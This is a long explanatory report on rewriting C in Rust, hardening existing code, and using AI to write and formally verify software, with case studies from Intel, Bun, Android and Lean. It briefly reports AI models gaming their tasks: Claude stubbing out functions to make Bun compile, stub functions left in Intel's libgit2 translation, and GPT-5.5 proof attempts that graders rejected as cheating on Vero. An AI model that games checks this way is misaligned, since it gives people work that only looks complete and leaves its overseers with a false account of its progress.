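Code that controls hardware or calls a C library needs operations that the compiler can't check, and programmers put these in blocks marked `unsafe`. Most of the usual checks still apply there (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*), but the programmer can also use raw pointers, which are plain addresses as in C. Rust's standard library contains many unsafe blocks, so even a program with no unsafe blocks of its own depends on them. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found bugs in that library that can cause memory errors in purely safe code.

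### Why C is hard to translate

Anyone translating C into Rust has to work out who owns each piece of memory, because C doesn't record it. Take a C function with this declaration:

```c
char *get_name(struct user *u);
```

Suppose a function in the original code returns the address of some text. The caller may have to free that text, or the text may belong to a user's record, in which case freeing it would be a bug. Rust requires a different declaration for each case, so unless a comment specifies which case applies, the translator has to read the function and the code that calls it.

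Translating C into Rust mechanically does not necessarily make it safer. C2Rust, the best-known mechanical translator, converts C using fixed rules. The blog post *Humanity is stained by the sins of C* shows its output for a function that swaps two numbers, given their addresses. C allows both addresses to be the same, but safe Rust doesn't let a function hold two mutable references to the same value at once. Because a caller might pass the same address twice, C2Rust uses raw pointers and marks the function unsafe, which leaves it no safer than the C.

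Language models write cleaner and safer Rust because they guess what the programmer meant, but they can guess wrong. A C loop that counts from 0 to 9 normally becomes a simple Rust loop over the same range. But the C loop can pass its counter's address to another function, which may change the counter and skip steps, and the simple Rust loop doesn't allow that. The blog post concludes that translating C into safe Rust is an ill-formed problem, because keeping everything C permits requires unsafe code, and a translator has to know what the programmer intended before it can leave anything out. Nobody can yet prove in general that a translation is correct, because Rust has no complete mathematical definition.

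This is a good argument against a perfect translator for all C programs, but a weaker one against translating a particular program, because engineers can find out which of C's freedoms that program uses and test whether the new version behaves like the old one.

### Intel's pipeline, step by step

DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) funds several teams that combine language models with conventional tools for analysing code. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, describe Intel's system, IDEAS. Ordinary software decides what to translate and when, and a language model only writes the code:

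1. IDEAS analyses the C program and puts its functions, data structures and global variables in order, so that each piece comes after the pieces it depends on.
2. For each piece, it gives the model the C code, the relevant Rust so far, and examples of how the rest of the program uses the piece. These examples often reveal what kind of data a pointer leads to when its declaration doesn't.
3. The model writes a Rust version. A setting makes the compiler reject all unsafe code, and the model tries again until the code compiles or it runs out of attempts.
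4. The model writes a wrapper through which the remaining C code can call the new Rust. Wrappers may contain unsafe code.
5. IDEAS puts the wrapped Rust into the original program in place of the C and runs the tests. If any fail, the model translates the piece again from scratch.
6. When everything is in Rust, IDEAS removes the wrappers. The program then has no unsafe code, but C programs can no longer call it.

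Testing the half-translated program catches mistakes early. This is especially important for data structures, because a mistake in one affects every function that uses it. IDEAS also tests each data structure separately by converting sample data from C to Rust and back, then checking that the data is unchanged.

The latest results, from August 2026, cover 80 small projects that MIT Lincoln Laboratory assembled for TRACTOR. Each project has 150 to 3,000 lines and uses pointers in ways that are hard to translate. A translation counted as a success only if it passed all the project's tests, which experts had written to run on both the C and Rust versions.

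| Model | Succeeded without test feedback | Succeeded with test feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 |

Some projects had only one test, so in a few of these successes the rewritten code may behave differently from the original. Neither model was among the strongest available by August.

Intel also tried translating a much larger program without using its tests. The program was a command-line tool built on libgit2, a library for working with the version histories that programmers keep in Git. Claude Opus 4.6 turned about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe code. It translated about 4,600 pieces at an average of 55 cents each, for a total of roughly $2,500, or just over 2 cents a line. The program compiled, but some commands crashed immediately. In one place the Rust compared the addresses of two pieces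 of data instead of their contents. Elsewhere the model had left functions as stubs, which compile but do nothing.

A developer spent eight hours on repairs, using another model at a cost of $6.50. The program then ran the official benchmark script without crashing, and one command, `git blame`, produced output identical to the C version's when run on Git's own code. This is encouraging, but it confirms the behaviour of only one of many commands.

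Many C programs have poor tests, so Intel had Claude Mythos Preview write new ones for 68 small libraries. The new tests averaged 88% branch coverage (the share of possible outcomes at the code's decision points that the tests try), at a typical cost of about $4 per library. They guided translation as well as tests written by experts did. This partly answers the worry that neglected libraries have too few tests to be translated safely, although none of these libraries had more than 3,500 lines. Such tests also check only that the translation behaves like the old program, so a translation that passes them may reproduce the old program's logic errors.

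Galois and its partners are working on a stricter check. *CRISP & CLEAR* describes two tools. CRISP combines language models with conventional analysis to turn C into safe Rust in small steps. CLEAR compares the two programs in LLVM, an intermediate form that compilers for both languages can produce, because LLVM has a mathematical definition that Rust lacks. CLEAR is also designed for programs that do several things at once, whose bugs may appear only when events happen in a certain order. Galois describes what the tools should do but gives no success rates, so Intel's figures are the better guide to what works today.

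### Android: writing only new code safely

Google left most of Android's existing C and C++ code alone and wrote more and more of its new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in six years, according to *Google's Shift to Rust Programming Cuts Android Memory Vulnerabilities by 52%*, and fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share didn't shrink merely because other flaws became more common.

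The total can fall even though the old code stays in place because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. Google (2024) explains that vulnerabilities have a half-life: as people find and fix them, the number left in a given body of code keeps halving over roughly equal periods. If programmers add fewer new ones, the total drifts down to a lower level:

flaws after *t* years = *L* + (*F* − *L*) × ½^(*t*/*h*)

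*F* is the number of flaws at the start, *h* is the half-life in years, and *L* is the level at which new flaws and fixes balance. Suppose a program has a steady 800 memory errors with a half-life of three years. Programmers must then be fixing about 165 a year and adding the same number. If they write half of the new code in Rust, they add about 82 a year and *L* is 400. After six years, 500 errors remain. If they write all the new code in Rust, *L* is close to zero and 200 remain.

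Android's Rust code has far fewer memory errors per line than its C and C++ code. Vander Stoep reports one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. This comparison overstates Rust's advantage, because people have been searching the C and C++ for much longer. But even if the Rust code contained another 99 such flaws, its rate would be 20 per million, still 50 times lower.

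The one flaw was in unsafe code, and Google caught it before release. About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines had memory vulnerabilities at the same rate as the C and C++ code, they would contain about 200. Programmers apparently take more care with unsafe blocks, which are short and easy for reviewers to find.

Rust also seems to have saved Google work. Engineers rolled back medium and large changes about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++, and code review took about 25% less time. This wasn't an experiment, so some of the difference may come from which tasks teams chose to do in Rust, though many engineers worked in both languages.

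Google's approach is too slow to harden software before AI hacking matures. It relies on years of finding and fixing flaws in old code, while open-weight models are only months behind the best ones. Defenders could shorten the half-life by searching faster, but only if maintainers can keep up with the reports. The approach also does little for finished libraries like zlib, which gain too little new code for writing it safely to matter much. Android still needs a lot of patching. Its November 2026 updates fixed over 200 vulnerabilities, including a critical one that let attackers run code without the user doing anything (Arghire 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*).

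### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, as C does. Bun often had memory leaks and use-after-free errors. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so it had a commercial interest in the success of the later rewrite in Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the fullest account of that work.

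Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to copy the old program's behaviour as closely as possible, leaving much of the unsafe code for later, whereas Intel's IDEAS insists on safe code and leaves some errors in behaviour to be fixed afterwards. Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then had it trace every field of every data structure to decide how long the program needs the field and which code should free it. Up to 64 copies of Claude then translated the 1,448 files. One copy wrote each piece of code, and two others reviewed it on the assumption that it was wrong.

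The first full draft had about 16,000 compiler errors. When told to make the code compile, Claude began replacing functions with stubs, the same shortcut that spoiled parts of Intel's translation, so Sumner changed the instructions. Bun's tests, around 60,000 of them making over a million checks, then guided the rest of the work. They were written in TypeScript, so they could test either version. On 14 May 2026, once every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports, Sumner made the Rust code the main version.

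The AI would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line. That is over ten times what Intel paid per line for libgit2, but the resulting program passed its tests. Sumner estimates that without AI, three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the job.

Bun's tests missed some bugs that the rewrite introduced. By July the team had found 19 and fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked for programming errors also added a file to a list. Zig ran that line in the finished product, but Rust's version of the check runs only during development, so users' copies never added the file.

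Another regression shows how Rust helps security. The translation reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Large projects reached the new limit and triggered an old bug that made the program try to write one place past the end of a list. The Rust version stopped when this happened. The Zig version would have overwritten whatever came next in memory on Mac and Linux, where its bounds checks were switched off.

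Later regressions are harder to count because they are mixed in with ordinary bugs. Sumner (2026) reports in *Bun v1.4.3* that a release on 10 October fixed 166 issues of all kinds.

Bun's switch from Zig to Rust left a lot of unsafe code. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI produced a week after the switch, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. According to the audit, safe code could replace about 9,300 of them, but about 4,000 would have to stay, many because they connect Bun to C and C++ libraries. The audit also found supposedly safe functions that could cause memory errors. By July, about 4% of Bun's Rust code was in unsafe blocks, the same share as in Android. But Android's engineers wrote their unsafe blocks deliberately and reviewed them closely, while many of Bun's are left over from Zig, so Android's low error rate may not apply to Bun. About a fifth of Bun's own code is also C++,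 and the engine that runs users' JavaScript is a separate C++ program.

The stable release came on 20 August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*), more than three months after the 11-day translation. It included many new features, so the rewrite wasn't the only cause of the wait. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen complained of repeatedly missed release dates and argued that so much unsafe code defeated the purpose of the rewrite. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, blamed Bun's troubles on its programming practices. Sumner partly agrees, writing that other Zig projects don't have the same bugs and that Bun mixes two ways of managing memory.

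Users have mostly been satisfied. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June with little sign of trouble. Prisma, which makes database tools, put the Rust version into production before the stable release because it behaved better than the Zig version in tests, though Prisma still wants someone to audit the unsafe code. The known benefits are mostly fewer crashes and lower memory use, and it is too early to tell whether attackers will find fewer ways in.

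### Microsoft's million lines a month

In a job advertisement, Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt said he hoped to eliminate the company's C and C++ by 2030. His guiding aim was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", using AI and conventional algorithms. Four days later, he added that this was a research project, that Microsoft was not using AI to rewrite Windows in Rust, and that Rust wasn't necessarily the language the project would settle on. The target is therefore Hunt's own and not a company plan.

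At that rate, Microsoft's supposed billion lines would take 1,000 engineer-months, or about 83 years of one person's work. Bun's translation was faster than the target, at almost 1.5 million lines a month, counting only the time until the tests passed. Counting the time until the stable release, the rate was about 150,000 lines a month, and by then several people were working on Bun.

Van Deursen worries that company boards will hear the slogan and wait for AI to fix their old systems. He advises them to start preparing now by separating each system into parts, learning what each part should do, writing tests, and making it possible to run old and new versions side by side. Bun had much of this in place before its rewrite began. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists similar conditions for repeating Bun's success: a motivated engineer who knows the code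 very well, extremely thorough tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well the rewrite will work.

### Making C safer without rewriting it

Several tools catch memory errors in existing C and C++ code while it runs. Like Rust's bounds checks, they usually stop the program when an error occurs, so an attacker may still be able to crash the program but can't use the error to take control of it.

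Hardened libraries are the easiest of these to adopt. C++ programmers use a standard library for lists, text and similar data, and a hardened version checks that each position the program accesses is in range. In 2024 Google reported that turning on these checks slowed its servers by about 0.3% on average and revealed more than 1,000 bugs. The checks need few changes to the code, but they miss most use-after-free errors and any errors in code that bypasses the library. Another hardened library, Android's memory allocator Scudo, puts inaccessible zones around large blocks of memory. One of these zones would have stopped attackers from exploiting the Rust flaw that Google caught in 2025.

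Fil-C, by the programmer Filip Pizlo, is a compiler that adds much more thorough checks. It keeps a hidden record of which data each pointer may reach and checks that record every time the pointer is used. It also doesn't reuse freed memory while a pointer could still lead there. Many well-known C programs need little or no change to work with it, but they can run up to about four times slower and use more memory. Every library in a program must also be compiled with Fil-C, and it can't yet handle an operating system's kernel. The slowdown would be too much for a browser, but probably acceptable for a mail server that spends most of its time waiting for the network.

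CHERI, from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, builds memory-safety checks into the processor. Each pointer grows from 64 to 128 bits to store the limits of the memory it may reach, and the processor blocks any access outside them. A hidden mark prevents a program from forging a pointer. Stopping use-after-free takes extra software that searches memory for outdated pointers and disables them. In 2021, Robert Watson, Ben Laurie and Alexander Richardson adapted a desktop system of about 6 million lines of code to CHERI by changing about 1,600 lines (0.026%). The researchers expect a mature design to slow programs by a few per cent. CHERI's great drawback is that it can't protect the computers people already own, because it needs new processors, which so far exist mainly as research prototypes and small chips for embedded devices.

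Memory tagging is a weaker hardware check that is closer to wide use. The processor labels each piece of memory and each pointer with a small number, and stops the program if a pointer's number doesn't match that of the memory it accesses. Arvinte and Cornelius recommend combining Intel's version with Rust, because safe Rust loses its guarantees where it interacts with hardware. Some devices can't run Rust because no Rust compiler supports them.

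For an old program with few tests, Fil-C is probably the quicker way to get protection, if the program's owner can accept the loss of speed. The C code stays the same, so nobody has to work out what the programmer meant. Rust is better for software that people will keep developing for years, because it catches many errors before release and adds little or no delay when the program runs; Bun became 2 to 5% faster after it was rewritten in Rust.

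### The case against translating everything

Many experts oppose wholesale translation even though they like Rust. The security company ReversingLabs interviewed several of them. Joel Marcey of the Rust Foundation thinks an all-Rust Windows or Linux is unlikely in the foreseeable future and would instead introduce Rust into selected parts. The engineer Jonathan Creekmore points out that the work includes checking that nothing broke as well as converting the code, and recalls that Java was supposed to replace COBOL but didn't. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation doubts that AI understands enough about large old systems.

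AI has weakened the objection about cost, because it can now write both code and tests. Intel's eight-hour repair and Bun's release suggest that engineers can check a large translation when they have a working original to compare it with. Robinson's doubt has held up better. Both projects still needed someone who could judge whether the program was behaving correctly, and such a person is hardest to find for the systems that people understand least.

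A second objection is that people may stop understanding the code. Piirainen noted that in one month Bun's AI account made 15,800 changes to the program, while Sumner made 790. Sumner answers that anyone who knew the Zig code can read the Rust, because the translation follows it closely. That is true of the original translation, but less so after months of changes that AI both wrote and reviewed.

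Google's half-life finding is a third objection. If old code has the fewest flaws per line, translating it removes few flaws and risks introducing new ones. But Google made the finding when searching old code was slow and expensive. Mythos Preview has since found decades-old flaws, such as the one in OpenBSD, so old code is no longer as safe as its age suggests.

These objections are weakest for parsers, the parts of a program that interpret incoming files and messages. Parsers are small, attackers can reach them easily, and a mistake in handling lengths can be disastrous. Google has replaced Chromium's parsers for PNG images, web fonts and the data format JSON with Rust versions, while leaving most of the browser in C++. Parsers are also easier to test than most code, because engineers can run the old and new versions on millions of real files and investigate every difference.

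## What can formal verification prove, and how much code can it cover?

A formal proof about a parser covers every possible file, for any property that someone can state precisely. Running the parser's old and new versions on millions of files can miss the one file that breaks the new version. The obstacle to formal proof has always been labour. Before AI, a team needed years to verify about 10,000 lines of code. AI agents now find many proofs in minutes, but the programs they have fully verified are still small, and people still have to decide what a program should do.

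### How a proof covers every file

The compression library zlib gives a good example. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops the proof assistant Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib in Lean with very little guidance. Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives the theorem in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). With simpler names, it is:

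```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 2^30) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Here `data` stands for any file and `level` for any compression setting. The condition `small` limits the theorem to files under about 1.07 billion bytes. The last line is the theorem's conclusion, that compressing the file and decompressing the result will succeed and return exactly `data`. Together these lines are the specification. The conversion took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof, according to AI Engineer (2026), which runs a conference for programmers.

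Anyone relying on this result can skip the proof but should read the specification carefully. The plain-English requirement has no size limit, but the theorem does, because Claude capped the number of steps while building the proof. In June 2026, Lean's developers presented a later version in which the user chooses the limit. The theorem also doesn't require compressed files to be smaller, so two functions that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it. It doesn't cover files that this compressor didn't produce, including the malicious files an attacker would send. The Lean version also passed zlib's existing tests, which check some of what the theorem leaves out.

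A toy compressor shows how a proof can cover infinitely many files. It replaces each run of a repeated character with the character and a count, so `aaab` becomes `(a,3)(b,1)`. It works from the end of the file to the front. If the character it reads matches the one in the front pair, it adds one to that pair's count. Otherwise, it puts a new pair with a count of one at the front. The decompressor writes out each character as many times as its count.

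An empty file comes back unchanged after compression and decompression. Suppose a file comes back unchanged, and we add one character to its front. The compressor either raises a count by one, so the decompressor writes one extra copy of that character, or makes a new pair, so the decompressor writes the character once. In both cases the old file follows, so the longer file also comes back unchanged. We can build any file from an empty one by adding characters to the front, so every file comes back unchanged.

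Attempting the proof can also expose a bug. Suppose the program stores each count in one byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255. The proof fails at the step that adds one to a count, because 255 plus one wraps round to 0 and the whole run disappears. A test would catch this only if it included a run of at least 256 identical characters.

Checking such an argument is mechanical, though finding one takes ingenuity. Lean's kernel, a few thousand lines of code, checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow from the ones before. The check is the same whether a professor, an AI or an attacker wrote the proof. Programmers have also written independent kernels in other languages, and if two of them disagreed, that would reveal a bug in one. A dishonest author could still change the theorem or add an axiom (an assumption that the kernel accepts without proof), so users have to check the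 theorem and the axioms themselves.

Specifications can rule out flaws that tests rarely reveal. In an example from de Moura, AI rewrites an encryption library, and the new version passes every test but takes slightly longer with some secret keys than with others. An attacker could learn about the key by timing the program. A specification can prevent this by requiring that the key never affects which steps the program takes. Sometimes the easiest specification is a slow program that is obviously correct. AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same answer.

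### The record before AI

The most famous verified program is seL4, a small operating-system core, or kernel, that mainly keeps other programs apart. It has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language (Zhang, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, 2026). The proof shows that a detailed description of the kernel does only what a shorter, abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the detailed description allows. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives 3,000 lines for the abstract description and over 100,000 for the proof. The proof has since grown to about 200,000 lines as the kernel has changed.

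According to that paper, the original proof took about 20 person-years. ARIA puts the work at 27 but gives no breakdown, so its figure may include designing the kernel or proving further properties later. The seL4 team thought repeating the work would take only 8 person-years, according to A Strange Attractor, presumably because the methods and tools now exist.

CompCert, a verified C compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. It guarantees that the compiled program does what the C code specifies, but not that the C code is right, so it would have preserved the Heartbleed flaw.

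The best test against real attackers came from HACMS, a DARPA programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. It applied formal methods to quadcopters, helicopters and cars, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes a trial in which researchers loaded the software into a helicopter's flight-control computer and invited expert hackers to break in. The hackers tried repeatedly and never gained control, although experienced hackers with direct access to a system almost always find a way in. One failed attack can't show that a system is secure, but it does test whether the specification covered what attackers would actually try, which a proof cannot do.

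### A formula for larger programs

A Strange Attractor uses seL4 to estimate how much work larger programs would need:

effort = *P* × (*n*/*L*)² ÷ *s*

*P* is the effort the reference project took and *L* is its length, here seL4's 20 person-years and 10,000 lines. *n* is the number of lines to verify, and *s* is how many times faster AI makes the work. A program of 100,000 lines is ten times as long as seL4, so without AI it would need 100 times the effort, or 2,000 person-years. With *s* = 10, that falls to 200 person-years, which would take forty people five years even if they could divide the work perfectly.

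Linux has 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many as seL4. With *s* = 10, the formula gives 20 × 4,000² ÷ 10, or 32 million person-years. That is over 4,000 times the 2008 estimate of 7,500 person-years for writing Linux. CISA's count of 26 million lines would reduce the answer to about 13.5 million person-years, which is still infeasible.

The last column of this table shows what would happen if effort grew in simple proportion to code size.

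| Program | Lines | Person-years without AI | With *s* = 10 | With *s* = 100 | With *s* = 10 and no square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | 55,000 | 605 | 61 | 6 | 11 |
| A 100,000-line program | 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| SQLite | 156,000 | 4,900 | 490 | 49 | 31 |
| Linux | 40 million | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million | 8,000 |

Because verification effort grows with the square of code size, making the work a hundred times faster lets the same team verify only ten times as much code. For Linux, making effort grow in direct proportion to code size would save far more work than any plausible speedup *s*.

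### Does effort really grow with the square?

The reference values are uncertain and come from one project, seL4. Using 8 or 27 person-years instead of 20 changes every answer in the table by the same proportion. The seL4 team designed the kernel with its proof in mind, so old code of the same length would probably take longer to verify.

Verification effort seems to grow in proportion to proof length, and proof length with the square of specification length. In parts of seL4, the specification grew roughly in proportion to the code. Together, these findings suggest that effort grows with the square of code size. A plausible reason is that in a tightly connected program, any operation might disturb any property that the rest of the program relies on, so each operation has to be checked against each property. Ten operations and ten properties need 100 checks, and twenty of each need 400.

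Modular proofs could avoid much of this. If engineers split the 100,000-line program into ten parts, each with a specification covering everything the other parts depend on, each part would take as much work as seL4. With *s* = 10, the total would fall from 200 person-years to 20, plus the work of specifying the boundaries. De Moura expects verified components to combine this way, because a proof about one part can rely on the specifications of the others without depending on their code.

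The logic is sound, but it works best for programs designed in separate parts. Most of the Linux kernel shares the same memory and has full control of the machine, so a mistake in the code for one device can break something elsewhere. If effort grew with an exponent of 1.5, halfway between linear and quadratic growth, Linux would still need about 500,000 person-years at *s* = 10.

Programs that do several things at once are even harder to verify. The multicore version of seL4 remains unverified, which A Strange Attractor attributes to a lack of good ways even to state the properties to be proved. Researchers have had more success verifying the designs of such systems than their full code. Veil, a tool built on Lean, proved that any number of computers following the Rabia protocol will always agree with each other. In the process, its developers found that an earlier verification contained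 an inconsistency, which two other tools had missed.

The formula also leaves out the work of writing the specification, which may become the largest cost as proofs get cheaper.

### What AI agents have verified

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine AI models specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in a language called Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust code, and 27% in Lean. The best single-model scores were 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively. Dafny tasks were probably easier because Dafny uses an automatic solver for much of the proof, while the models' training in Lean was mostly on mathematics rather than programs.

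Most tasks involved a single function, and a solution typically took fewer than 100 lines. When the researchers inspected a sample of the successes, they found that in nearly a quarter of them the model had solved a different problem from the one intended. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) set a harder test. It turned parts of 43 real projects into Lean exercises with a total of 2,705 specifications, and gave each agent 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove every specification. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight. Unfinished projects offer much weaker protection, because the code may violate the specifications left unproved.

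The remaining proofs usually depended on an invariant, a property that stays true whatever the program does. In the toy compressor, one invariant is that no count is ever zero. Larger programs can have many invariants that depend on one another, and agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of finding the facts that the specifications shared. In the completed projects, by contrast, helper theorems typically made up over 70% of the proof text, and nearly every agent that finished a project used at least one helper theorem for two or more specifications. Another 14% of GPT-5.5's failures were attempts that graders rejected as cheating.

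These projects were also much smaller than most software that needs hardening. GPT-5.5 typically wrote 65 lines of program and about 1,100 lines of proof, or 17 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 21 for seL4 now. AI has made proofs easier to write but not obviously shorter. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and Opus 4.8 was often still writing proofs when its time ran out, so repeating the test today would probably give better results.

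Large companies are further ahead on new code. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust and verifying it in Lean. Its engineers write ordinary Rust, which a tool called Aeneas translates into Lean, and they adapt the proofs when the code changes. Lean's developers quote Son Ho of the SymCrypt team as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Verified code can also be fast. Amazon has deployed a verified program that adds random noise to data to protect people's privacy, and for one kind of noise it runs more than twice as fast as a common unverified alternative.

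Signal Shot is a more ambitious effort to verify the Signal messaging app's protocol and the Rust code that implements it. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers are working on it. Researchers had already proved important security properties of the protocol, but those proofs don't guarantee that the code implements it correctly. The project has yet to show that AI-assisted proofs can cover a widely used program of this size.

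### How much does AI speed up the work?

The clearest estimate of *s* from a substantial proof about software comes from Ilya Sergey at the National University of Singapore, who used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. The borrow checker, like Rust's compiler, checks that a program uses references to data safely. The 39,000 lines of Lean took 27 working days, and Sergey estimated that they would have taken five to six months without AI, which makes *s* between 4 and 5. Claude handled the routine cases and repairs, but Sergey had to supply the new ideas.

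The zlib conversion suggests a much higher figure. At the seL4 team's pace of about 5,000 lines of proof per person-year, 32,000 lines would have taken one person more than six years, and at the CompCert team's pace about two. Doing it in a week implies a speed-up of roughly 100 to 300 times. But AI may use more lines than a human expert would, and the zlib theorem covers much less of the program's behaviour than seL4's proof does.

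AI has advanced even faster in mathematics. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of well-known open problems. On 29 October, four models tied at 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), which accepts only proofs that Lean has checked. According to Epoch AI, its problems are at graduate and advanced undergraduate level. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took under six minutes and cost 56 cents per problem. If *s* measured only the search for a proof of a clearly stated theorem, it might now be in the hundreds or thousands.

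But the slowest remaining steps limit the speed-up for a whole project. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *a* times faster and the rest takes as long as before,

*s* = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*a*)

If AI does 80% of the work 1,000 times faster, the project gets only about 5 times faster, and even if AI does 99%, it gets only about 91 times faster. The autumn results show that *a*, the speedup on the work AI does, has become very large, but a software project benefits fully only if people have little work left to do.

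Proofs about software also differ from proofs in mathematics. A famous conjecture usually has a short statement that experts have studied for decades, and its proof can draw on Lean's library of more than 270,000 theorems. A program has its own data structures and rules, so much of the groundwork is new. Its specification may run to thousands of lines, and the proof may consist of many fairly simple cases that all have to fit together. If the code turns out to be wrong, someone has to repair it and redo part of the proof. Unlike a mathematical theorem, the program will also keep changing after it has been verified, so its proof may need updating.

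Long programs also slow down proof tools. Before a proof assistant can check a program, it has to break the code and its specification down into thousands of small claims. Lean's developers say the time this step takes has so far grown faster than the length of the program. They have built a replacement whose running time grew in proportion to length in a test of up to 1,000 repeated steps, and they consider it necessary for verifying software as large as Signal.

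For small components with clear specifications, *s* is probably well above 10 by now, so A Strange Attractor's forecast of 3 to 10 over the next few years looks too low. For large old programs, there is no comparable evidence that *s* has reached 10.

### ARIA's eight-week trials

ARIA's £20 million call for AI-assisted verification should produce better evidence. Each team, typically two to four people, has six weeks to build and verify a component. An independent team with full view of the work then attacks it for a week, and everyone spends a final week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. Four people working for six weeks is about half a person-year. By the formula, that is enough to verify about 5,000 lines if *s* is 10, or 16,000 if it is 100. The amount of code each team verifies per cycle will therefore give a rough measure of *s*.

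ARIA prefers components that can protect old systems without replacing them. One suggested target is the part of an SSH server that handles connections before users log in. Administrators use SSH to control computers remotely, so a flaw there can give an attacker control of millions of machines. Another is software that controls which devices on a private network may contact each other, with a proof that a device loses access once someone revokes it. Teams have to publish their specifications and proofs. The programme runs until the end of November 2027, so most of its results are still to come.

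### Can AI recover a lost specification?

Most old programs have no formal specification, and many have little documentation. Researchers disagree about whether AI can work out what such a program is supposed to do.

Some evidence suggests that AI can help write specifications and find mistakes in them. Ye and colleagues had AI draft specifications for 30 of their projects from Python code, its documentation and its tests, and people then reviewed the drafts. *VeriBench* contains 452 tasks in which an agent has to turn Python code into Lean code with specifications and proofs. De Moura argues that trying to prove that a program meets a specification exposes mistakes in the specification. This happened in *Vero*, where agents found several errors that the human reviewers had missed. They proved, for example, that no program could meet one of the specifications.

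A Strange Attractor is more doubtful, because AI can help people write down what they want only if they know what they want. It cites a 2024 paper that found ten mistakes in specifications for real libraries, including an Amazon encryption library. Ammann, who runs ARIA's programme, also told SoTA Letters that getting specifications right for real systems remains hard. Old COBOL code presents another problem, because a proof needs a mathematical definition of the programming language. A 1990s attempt to define COBOL covered only 40% of the language, according to the people who made it.

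Most of the examples that favour AI are programs whose purpose is well known. *Vero* used popular Python libraries, and *VeriBench* includes textbook algorithms and functions from Python's standard library. Neither shows that AI could do the same for a pension system whose designers retired long ago. Proving a specification can also show that two requirements contradict each other, but not that a requirement is missing.

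Heartbleed shows why AI can't rely on code alone to work out a specification. An AI that had only the faulty OpenSSL code might have concluded that a reply should be as long as the sender claims, and then proved the program correct. The published standard for the feature required programs to discard messages whose stated length was too large. An AI that also had the standard could have written the right specification and found that the code violated it. Compression formats, encryption and internet protocols mostly have such standards, so AI has a good chance of recovering specifications for the shared libraries that matter most.

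Some useful specifications don't depend on a program's purpose. For example, no program should read past the end of its data. AI can try to prove that old C code meets this specification without knowing what the code is for, but such a proof wouldn't rule out a missing password check.

Business rules are the hardest case. Suppose an old program rounds some pensions down by a penny. The law may require this, or a programmer may have made a mistake, and the code looks the same either way. Engineers can still use the old program as the specification and prove that a new version always gives the same results. This prevents the rewrite from introducing new errors but preserves the old ones, including any that attackers can use. To remove the old errors, someone who knows the pension rules has to decide which behaviour is right.

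## What can attackers still use when code is rewritten or proved?

A program can be memory-safe, or come with a correct proof, and still let an attacker in. It may have a kind of flaw that the language or specification doesn't cover, or the flaw may be in the software or cryptography it relies on. Attackers can also steal a password instead of attacking the code. Only about a third of the breaches investigators examined in 2025 began with a software flaw.

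### Wasmtime, a Rust program with critical flaws

Wasmtime runs untrusted code. Fastly uses it to run customers' programs on its own cloud computers. Each customer supplies a module in WebAssembly, a compact format for programs, and a compiler called Cranelift turns the module into machine code. The module should stay inside a sandbox, where it can use only its own memory and the functions that the host gives it. Wasmtime's developers, members of the Bytecode Alliance, wrote it in Rust with little unsafe code.

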